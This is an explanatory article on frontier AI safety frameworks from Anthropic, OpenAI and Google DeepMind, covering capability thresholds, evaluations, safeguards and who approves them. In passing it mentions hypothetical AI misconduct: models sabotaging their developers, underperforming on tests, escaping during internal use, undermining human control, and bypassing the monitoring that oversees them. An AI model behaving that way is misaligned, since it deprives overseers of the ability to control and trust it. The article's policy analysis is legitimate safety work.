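# Frontier AI safety frameworks: what they require of developers and how far their tests can be trusted

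## What a frontier safety framework is

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a company that builds advanced AI models sets out which abilities of those models would be dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do if a model has them. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. The best-known frameworks come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies that make Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. "Scaling policy" is an older name that is still used for all such frameworks.

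Frontier safety frameworks address catastrophes. The first, by Anthropic (2023), covers events that a model causes directly, that would not have happened without it, and that are on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic addresses bias, misinformation and privacy elsewhere.

The core of a framework is a conditional promise. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, gives its general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, or delay release or further development until it does. A developer whose models cannot do X only has to keep testing them.

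Testing matters because developers do not know beforehand everything a new model will be able to do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the problem to carmaking in remarks that Anthropic published for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. If each new model of car had some chance of gaining a dangerous new power, such as a rocket boost, carmakers would need a way to check for such powers and a plan for when they found one.

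### One commitment from start to finish

Karnofsky works through a deliberately simplified example about chemical and biological weapons. The example overlaps heavily with what the companies have written.

A frontier safety framework starts with a threat model, a specific account of who could use a model to cause which harm, and by what steps. For example, a person with the right expertise and a modest budget could make some chemical and biological weapons. Few people have that expertise, and very few of them want to use it this way. But an expert might be able to coach a novice remotely by exchanging photographs and video. If a model could do the expert's part, every user would have such a coach, and vastly more people would be able to carry out an attack. This is a hypothesis, as Karnofsky acknowledges.

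The next part is the threshold, which he calls a tripwire. A model reaches it when it can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He assumes the person has a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. A "substantial chance" might be anything above 10 percent.

Ideally, a developer would test whether a model has reached this point by giving such people basic equipment and the model, asking them to build the weapon, and comparing their results with those of a control group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use substitutes. The most realistic and most expensive is a set of laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen. Another is a study in which a human expert plays the part of the model over Slack, which shows where novices get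 stuck and provides material for quicker tests. The cheapest is a set of questions about biology and chemistry. Such simple tests were the most common kind when Karnofsky wrote.

An easy test can rule out a dangerous capability but can't confirm one. If testers try hard to get a model's best performance and it still does badly on questions much simpler than the real task, it is probably a poor adviser on weapons. If it does well, the developer learns much less, because guiding a novice through months of laboratory work is much harder than answering questions.

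A developer that waited for proof that a model had crossed the threshold would act too late, so it acts when test results suggest that the threshold is near. For example, in its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), Google DeepMind planned "early warning evaluations" with a pass mark that would flag any model likely to reach a threshold before the next round of tests. The company aimed to repeat them after every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training effort that also accounts for better algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning.

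Once a model reaches the tripwire, Karnofsky's example calls for two safeguards. The developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights, the numbers produced by training that effectively are the model. The first safeguard depends on the second because anyone who holds the weights can run the model on their own machines and train away its refusals. Theft therefore defeats the developer's other precautions, as does publishing the weights as an "open" model. A developer that cannot manage both safeguards should neither release the model nor keep it, which in practice probably means pausing development once the warning signs appear.

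Finally, developers publish their test results and safety decisions in a system card, released with the model. Anthropic promised a version of this in 2023, called a "model card". Since February 2026 it has also committed to publishing periodic Risk Reports. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that these reports go further than a system card because they assess the overall risk and give the company's reasons for proceeding.

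### Capability, propensity and use inside the company

The weapons example concerns capability, which is what a model is able to do. Propensity is what a model tends to do without being told to. When the risk is misuse, a person supplies the bad intention, so capability is most of what matters. But Anthropic's first policy also warned of catastrophe from models that act with growing autonomy, spread, and behave against the wishes of the people who built or use them, without any person intending harm. For that risk, a capability test measures how much harm a model could do, but not how likely it is to try.

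A model can pose risks before its public release. Staff often use a model before the public can, or instead of the public, which is called internal deployment. Anthropic distinguished deployment risks, which arise from using a model and include misuse by the company's own employees, from containment risks, which arise from merely having the model, since it could be stolen or could escape during internal use. A commitment that covered only public release would miss many of these risks.

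### Where the idea came from

The proposal came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that in 2023 went by the name ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asks a developer for five things:

- limits, the observations that would make further scaling unsafe
- protections, the measures needed to contain the risk
- evaluation, the procedures for catching early warning signs
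- response, including readiness to pause
- accountability, so that outsiders can tell whether the developer is keeping to its policy

Anthropic's policy took effect a week before METR's page appeared on 26 September 2023, but Anthropic wrote that it had designed its commitments in the spirit of a framework by the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, as METR was then called. The policy arranged these commitments in AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens, and placed Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, at level 2. It defined level 3, and Anthropic promised to define level 4 before training any level 3 model. Anthropic also committed to pause whenever it could scale up models faster than it could meet the safety requirements.

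OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. It would rate each as low, medium, high or critical, before and after safeguards. It would release only models at medium or below after safeguards, and continue to develop only those at high or below. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, published on 17 May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. Karnofsky noted that the company had not said which safeguards went with which threshold and would decide case by case.

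Four days later, the UK and Republic of Korea governments backed the idea in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which records a voluntary agreement by sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. "In the extreme", the company would not develop or deploy a model at all. Companies could define thresholds by capability, but also by risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. The commitments define frontier AI as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so the models they cover change as the field advances. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February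 2025 (MLex, 2025).

### Who has one now

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers with a published framework as of December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Williams and Freund gave the same total in March 2026. The frameworks themselves have changed faster than the list of developers. Google DeepMind's reached version 3.1 in April 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* shows Anthropic's at version 3.4.

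METR also checked each framework for nine elements.

| Element | Developers, of 12 | Absent at |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Security of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | none |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full elicitation of capabilities in tests | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
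| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Accountability | 12 | none |
| Updates to the policy | 12 | none |

Twelve is a somewhat generous count if a framework means an if-then commitment. By METR's entries, only six developers combined capability thresholds with conditions for halting both deployment and development: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to pause. The entries also record that an element is present, which is little evidence of how demanding it is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve developers' documents, found that a company adopting every leading practice of its peers would get 54 percent, three times the median score.

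No Chinese developer is among the twelve. Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI all signed the Seoul commitments, but at the end of 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed them as signatories without a framework, along with Mistral, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not signatories. Z.ai has indicated that it is working on a plan for existential risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Chinese firms also have their own AI Safety Commitments, and METR refers readers to a Carnegie article on how closely these mirror the Seoul text.

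A company can publish a framework and still score poorly on safety overall. The Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). xAI was on METR's list of published frameworks, while DeepSeek and Mistral were on none of the lists.

### The case for conditional commitments

METR argued in 2023 that people who disagree about AI risk could still agree on a policy of this kind. People who expect catastrophe soon should expect the commitment to halt development soon, while people who find the worry premature should expect it to require little more than some testing. METR added the condition that the evaluations must be accurate enough. Karnofsky makes the same case and adds that a company that expects a dangerous capability in a given number of years knows what it must have built by then and can hire for it. Both also saw the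 policies as practice for regulation and did not think voluntary promises would be enough. METR edited its page a month after publication because some readers worried that others would think it was proposing a substitute for regulation.

The argument depends on four premises, all of which must hold, though neither text lists them. For example, even excellent safeguards don't protect the public if a poor test leads the developer to leave them off.

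1. Developers can define the dangerous capabilities in advance. This is awkward because, as Anthropic observed, the higher levels describe systems that nobody has built. Karnofsky grants that the risks people study today may turn out to be the wrong ones, and that harms which build up through many small incidents fit the scheme badly. His reply is that a wrong guess need not be wasted effort: secure storage of the weights helps against many dangers, including some that nobody has thought of yet.

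2. Tests detect the capabilities in time. A test can fail by missing a danger or by raising the alarm so often that people stop heeding it, and METR said it was not assured that anyone could build tests that avoid both. Timing adds a difficulty. Better prompts, tools or further training can bring out abilities that a model did not show in testing, and Karnofsky doubts that a developer will ever be able to rule out a capability completely.

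3. Adequate safeguards are ready when a model needs them. A commitment to have safeguards does not bring them into existence. Karnofsky described reliable refusal of harmful requests as an open problem in 2024. For the most extreme capabilities, such as automating AI research itself, METR thought that adequate protection might need advances in basic science on no predictable schedule, and that a developer might have to commit to an indefinite pause.

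4. Developers keep their word. The promise becomes expensive at the moment it starts to matter, when a company has a powerful model in hand and competitors close behind. If only the careful companies stop, the careless ones take the lead. METR and Karnofsky both allowed for an escape clause for this reason. In METR's version a developer could go on scaling if it judged the risk from its rivals unacceptable and had exhausted the alternatives, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that what it was doing was no longer safe. Anthropic gave the behaviour of competitors as its main reason for the revision of February 2026, which Williams and Freund report that Karnofsky himself led.

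## Capability thresholds: what counts as dangerous

To prepare for a dangerous capability, a developer must first describe it in terms that someone could later check. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) has four such descriptions, or capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas. High means a significant increase in an existing kind of danger, and Critical means a new kind with no ready precedent. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) has Critical Capability Levels for models that could contribute to severe harm. In April 2026, Google added lower Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe.

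These texts may soon change. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Anthropic was considering an update in November, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

### The thresholds now in force

The table gives the definitions in shortened form.

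| Domain | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Known weapons: can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and deploy, a potentially catastrophic weapon. Novel weapons: can replace the world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production of a biological threat without human help | Critical: helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale (also covers radiological and nuclear threats). Tracked: helps the same actors enough to create a material risk of significant harm |
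| Cyberattack | None | High: automates whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal | Critical: helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
| AI research | Can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | High: equals a strong mid-career engineer as assistant to every OpenAI researcher. Critical: is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Critical, acceleration: has sped up AI progress substantially over historical rates. Critical, automation: can do all the work of any Google team that improves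 AI, at similar cost |
| Misalignment | People rely on the system so heavily, and it is capable enough of subterfuge, that catastrophic sabotage is plausible | None (related abilities are "research categories") | Tracked: has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control |
| Manipulation | None | None since April 2025 | Critical, "exploratory": can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm at severe scale |

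The entries for biology look alike, but each company measures a model's help against a different baseline. OpenAI compares it with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares it with the best models of 2023. A fixed date matters because models improve in small steps. If a developer compared each model only with the one before, it might never find a significant difference, even if the small differences added up to a large one over ten models.

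The companies differ in how much acceleration of AI research they would accept. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace, meaning that one year brings as much progress as two would have at the baseline rate. If compute and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in an ordinary year, a model's effective scale grows ninefold, so doubling the pace would mean growth of about 81-fold in a year. OpenAI's Critical level is a fivefold speed-up sustained for several months, and Google gives no figure. The same acceleration could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold while still being well short of OpenAI's.

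Anthropic's misalignment threshold depends on how people use a model as well as on what the model can do. The same model might be below the threshold as a public chatbot but above it when given access to the code that trains its successors. Google defines its level by abilities alone. OpenAI has no misalignment threshold, but it studies related abilities, including acting for long periods without direction, underperforming on tests, replicating autonomously and undermining safeguards. It calls these research categories because it does not think it can measure them rigorously yet, or because they are dangerous mainly through their effect on other risks.

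Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, the domain in which OpenAI made its first Critical-level finding.

Meta and xAI use different kinds of thresholds. In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to cause one. A model that offers only help people can already get elsewhere would not cross that threshold, however dangerous the help. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 sets numerical limits on test results. The company's model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted questions and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. The advantage of such limits is that anyone can check them. But the results measure how a model behaves with its safeguards in place. An extremely capable model that usually refuses would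 pass, and so would a model too weak to help anyone.

### Scores, warning levels and compute

A capability threshold is a claim about what could happen in the world, for example that a novice could use the model to make a weapon. A test score is evidence for or against that claim. People often confuse the two because a developer needs a number at which to act, and attention soon shifts to that number. But a model can score well on questions and still be a poor guide in the laboratory, as in Karnofsky's example.

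Google's early warning evaluations flag a model when it reaches what the company now calls an alert threshold. Google may base this threshold on test results, expert opinion and other information, and can raise it later if it decides that a model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. This is sensible if the threshold was badly set, but it also lets a company under pressure to release a model raise its own threshold.

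Alert thresholds and Tracked Capability Levels are both below a critical level. Reaching an alert threshold means that a model may soon pose a danger, whereas a model at a Tracked Capability Level already poses a danger of a lesser kind. Google assesses the remaining risk from a model at a Tracked Capability Level before deploying it externally.

Thresholds based on training compute don't require testing the model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer knows this figure in advance and other people can estimate it, so it works well for deciding which models deserve scrutiny. But it is a poor guide to what a model can do, because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same amount of computation. OpenAI observed in 2025 that advances in reasoning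 could bring out new capabilities with less training than before.

### What it means to rule a capability out

A developer rules out a capability by showing, with enough confidence, that its model is below the threshold. If it cannot show this, its evidence is too weak to exclude the danger, but the model may still lack the capability.

Showing that a model falls below a danger threshold can take many attempts. Karnofsky's threshold is a 10 percent chance that a novice with the model succeeds. If the true chance were 10 percent, thirty independent attempts in a realistic trial would all fail about 4 percent of the time (0.9 to the power of 30), so thirty failures would be fairly good evidence that the true chance is lower. Excluding a 1 percent chance with similar confidence would take about three hundred failures. This reasoning holds only if the trial resembles the real task and nobody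 later gets better performance from the model than the testers did, which are the assumptions people dispute most.

In early August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it released that September, had reached the Critical level for cyberattack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had not classified the model as Critical. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said that Astra "may meet" the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that, after more tests, the company believed Astra did meet it. The early August finding alone would not have justified that conclusion.

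A developer can still take precautions on the weaker finding. By 10 August, for example, OpenAI had paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. That seems right, since the alternative was to wait for proof. But readers learn little about a model from "we cannot rule it out" unless the developer also describes its tests, because a company that had run no tests could truthfully say the same of any model.

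Under some definitions, a model can reach a threshold without proof that it is dangerous. A model reaches Google's level for stealth and awareness when Google cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. Anthropic's misalignment threshold is similar because it requires only that sabotage be plausible.

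Anthropic's threshold for AI research also allows a finding based on a forecast, because the company can "observe or expect" the doubling. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic used this option in a filing to investors on 10 November 2026, determining that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published a system card in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model had not met the threshold. These judgments can both be true, since the filing relied on expectations about future models. Zinner points out that waiting for measured progress would mean making the decision after the research it is supposed to govern, but also that readers have too little of Anthropic's forecasting evidence to check the determination.

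### Would two careful assessors agree?

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons if it can "significantly help" someone with a basic technical background make and deploy them. Two careful people could look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model meets this threshold.

People applying these thresholds might disagree first about whom the model would be helping. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics as an example of a basic technical background. A civil engineer and a microbiologist both have one, but the microbiologist would need much less help to make a biological weapon. OpenAI specifies a basic *relevant* technical background, which is slightly narrower. Anthropic's definition also leaves open how much time and money the person has, what they could have done without the model,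 and how likely success must become. Karnofsky's simplified tripwire was more definite, specifying $50,000, six months and perhaps a 10 percent chance of success.

The word "significantly" is even harder to interpret, because the definition doesn't specify whether to judge the model's help by the relative or the absolute change in risk. Suppose that making a weapon takes five steps. Without the model, a novice has a 50 percent chance of completing each of the first four and a 2 percent chance of completing the fifth. The model raises the chance for each of the first four to 70 percent but doesn't help with the fifth. If the steps are independent, the novice's chance of finishing rises from about 0.12 percent to about 0.48 percent. One assessor might call this significant help because a catastrophe is now almost four times as likely, while another might disagree because the novice still fails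 more than 99 times in 100.

People would agree that a model is below the threshold if it can only repeat a textbook, and above it if it can take most beginners all the way to a working weapon. But developers most need a clear definition of the threshold for the models in between.

Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It has therefore stopped organising its policy around fixed safety levels and instead recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold. It acknowledges that, under this approach, two developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. To address this, it would prefer that third parties govern all the leading developers and decide which arguments are adequate.

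More precise wording would help, but perhaps less than one would hope. Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, is numerical, but assessors still had trouble applying it. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had accelerated by a factor of less than 2. METR, which reviewed that part of the report with access to the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. According to Zinner, METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Assessors with nearly the same evidence could not settle whether the threshold had been crossed, though they could say what they disagreed about.

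Developers can therefore only partly define dangerous capabilities in advance. They can name a danger early enough to build tests for it, but they have not set thresholds in a way that lets the test results settle whether a model has crossed one. Until they do, a developer can choose the interpretation that suits it when finding that a model has crossed a threshold would be expensive.

### What belongs on the list

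Companies also disagree about which dangers should have a threshold at all, and persuasion is the clearest case. OpenAI tracked it in the framework of December 2023 and dropped it in April 2025. Since then OpenAI has tracked a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- plausible: there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm
- measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm
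- severe: the harm would be the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage
- net new: people could not bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021
- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to repair it

Persuasion fits the last criterion poorly. Propaganda usually works over months, and other people can counter it. It is also hard to link a model's score on a single-conversation persuasion test to a risk of thousands of deaths. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

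According to Fortune (2025), critics objected that OpenAI's decision made it voluntary, rather than mandatory, to test whether models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. The same article cites Cornell and MIT researchers who found that conversations with chatbots could lead people to question conspiracy theories. Persuasiveness is therefore not dangerous in itself, but this does not distinguish it from biological knowledge, which can be used to make both vaccines and weapons. The better argument for OpenAI's decision is about measurement.

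In the same revision, OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological threats from the tracked list to the research categories and split up its old category of model autonomy. It made self-improvement a tracked category of its own because it saw a distinct danger that AI capabilities would accelerate too fast for anyone to follow. Autonomous replication and long-range autonomy became research categories because OpenAI considered their threat models not mature enough.

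In September 2025 Google took the opposite approach to OpenAI on persuasion and added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. Google describes the research as nascent and the level as exploratory, and warns that it may change the level substantially. It accepts that manipulation does its damage slowly and that society can defend itself, and cites this as a reason for moderate security around the model. Under OpenAI's criterion, the same considerations would keep the risk off the tracked list.

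Google's choice to list a threshold seems better than a rule that admits only sudden or irreparable harms. Karnofsky had already conceded that if-then commitments are poorly suited to harms that build up through many small incidents, and such a rule makes that weakness permanent. A listed threshold at least obliges the company to assess the capability before it first releases a new frontier model. The objection is that nobody yet knows what result should count as alarming, so Google could interpret the outcome however it likes.

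### Limits on risk instead of capability

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues for a more direct approach, which is to state how much risk is too much. A risk threshold combines the size of a harm with its probability. For example, it might limit how many percentage points a model can add to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Aviation regulators already work this way. They want the chance of a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to be no higher than about one in a billion per flight hour.

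The main argument for risk thresholds is that people care about risk, and capability matters because it contributes to risk. How much it contributes depends on how many people want to do harm and how good the defences are. As these change, a capability threshold written in 2024 may become too strict or too lax by 2027. A risk threshold would also let a company compare biological and cyber dangers on one scale.

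The reply, which the three authors largely accept, is that nobody can estimate the risk reliably. In the example of the novice with the five steps, the model adds about 0.36 percentage points to the chance that an attempt succeeds. If a successful attack kills 10,000 people and ten groups try each year, the model adds roughly 350 expected deaths a year. If one group tries each decade, it adds between three and four. The estimates for the same model differ a hundredfold because they depend on how often groups try, which no laboratory test can measure.

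For this reason Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to work out where the capability thresholds should be, and then base most decisions on the capability thresholds. Risk estimates could play a larger part in these decisions if they improve. They also think that regulators, rather than companies, are the most legitimate people to decide how much risk the public should bear.

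It is a good compromise, mainly because a capability threshold already contains a guess about risk. A company that worries about novices but not experts has assumed something about who attempts attacks, and it would be better to write that assumption down. The three leading frameworks don't go that far. OpenAI quantifies severe harm but not its probability, and Google refers to an "acceptable" level of risk while granting that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Google's definitions also mix capability with risk. A model reaches the critical level for cyberattack only if its help would add "expected harm at severe scale", so an assessor must estimate risk to decide whether the model has the capability.

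### A limit on general capability

All of these approaches require somebody to think of the danger first. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a shared limit on general capability, which would not require this, and suggested measuring capability mainly by perplexity.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. During training a model learns to assign a probability to each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Testers give it text that it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The average of the negative logarithms is the log-perplexity, or cross-entropy loss:

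log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token *i*, given the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens. With natural logarithms, which are usual, perplexity is *e* raised to the log-perplexity, and lower values are better. A log-perplexity of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7, meaning the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November that new abilities come mostly from better prediction, and that later training and prompting bring out what is already there. He put the log-perplexity of GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, at about 0.99 and that of GPT-4 at about 0.91, where a lower figure means better prediction. He wrote that models began to show transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8, and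 that at about 0.76 a model started to produce groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but he does not know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them.

He therefore wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to today's monitors of chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before answering.

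Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed two principles on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is to limit how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, with limits that could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman say the test for passing the first threshold should concern how well people can monitor the models. They call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other evaluations, but they do not say where the first limit should be. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control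 Question* (2026).

Pachocki himself lists four difficulties with using perplexity as a measure. Developers use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. It also does not capture progress outside the first phase of training, including chain-of-thought reasoning, which has improved models drastically. Nobody knows the lowest achievable perplexity, and near that value a small improvement in the score would mean a large gain in ability.

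The third difficulty, and the most serious for a safety limit, is that perplexity can miss large gains in capability. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later training and the move to reasoning models. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have let most of that progress through. Mowshowitz still thinks the measure is highly useful as one among several, and Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural basis for limits. Another METR staff member, writing in a personal capacity, thought it much better than compute for this purpose, since efficiency gains seem to drive much of the acceleration in AI research.

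Comparing results between companies may be the easier problem. OpenAI's published figures are for its own internal codebase, which outsiders normally cannot use. But Microsoft, with OpenAI's permission, tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same data and reported 0.819, close to the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two numbers are comparable because Microsoft's model divides text into tokens the same way OpenAI's does. For models that divide text differently, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested measuring bits per byte of text instead, along with new shared data.

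A perplexity limit has no threat model behind it, and by Pachocki's account nobody could have said beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. Any particular number would therefore be hard to defend to a company that had to stop there. But that ignorance is also a reason to want such a limit, because it would oblige developers to stop and look for dangers the named thresholds don't cover before entering a range where past experience suggests surprises. It would work best as an addition to the named thresholds, and OpenAI's mention of other evaluations suggests that the company agrees.

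Amodei published his own proposal on the same day as Altman and Brockman. According to InfoCom's report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he wants American law to allow a model's training or use to be blocked when its capabilities exceed certain limits and its safeguards have not improved to match. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the model, so its developer would no longer be the only one judging it.

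## What a developer must do when a threshold is crossed

When a model crosses a threshold, its developer must know which safeguards to apply, when they must be in place, and who can approve them as adequate. The three leading companies differ most on timing. OpenAI requires some safeguards during training, while Google requires most safeguards only at release. Anthropic keeps one set of protections running permanently and otherwise relies on published reports and executive approval.

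| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before public release | ASL-3 protections or better against chemical and biological weapons, at all times | High, in biology and cyber: enough safeguards against misuse to "sufficiently minimize" the risk | A finding that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Before internal use | No fixed safeguard. Publishes an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | High, in cyber: safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use | The same finding, but only for high-risk uses and only at the AI research and misalignment levels |
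| During training | No fixed safeguard | High: security controls. Critical: a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, which must then be in place | Security for the weights |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Who can overrule | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if marginal risk is central to the case | A committee of the board | Not stated |

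### Safeguards and the people who approve them

Anthropic's permanent protections are called ASL-3, after the third of its old AI Safety Levels. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve them to defend against people with a basic technical background who want help with known chemical or biological weapons. They include classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers), exemptions for trusted users, bug bounties, and security for the model's weights.

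In October 2024 plans that it called non-binding, Anthropic described how its safeguards would work together. Classifiers would score an answer while the model was still writing it. A cheap model would later scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. When someone found a new jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets around the safeguards, staff would quickly retrain the classifiers. For novel weapons, Anthropic now promises protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses. It also promises to advise policymakers on detecting such threats early.

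At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive make the main decisions. The officer, who carries out the policy, approves relevant training and deployment decisions and interprets the policy where it is unclear. The officer and the chief executive together approve each Risk Report and decide what follows from it, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees meant to keep the company to its public-benefit mission. Because Risk Reports appear only every three to six months, Anthropic can start using a model internally between reports and explain the decision in the next one.

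OpenAI sets firmer deadlines. A model rated High in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before release. One rated High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, because a model that can break into computer systems might also bypass the monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control every other risk. A High rating in AI research requires only security controls.

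OpenAI must have safeguards in place while developing any model that has reached the Critical level, or that it forecasts will reach it, whether or not it plans a release. It must also "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. Development can then resume, but OpenAI must still put sufficient safeguards in place.

The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across OpenAI, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate appoints its members for one-year terms, makes the final decision, and may accept any remaining risk. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", meaning that leadership can decide without it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse a decision.

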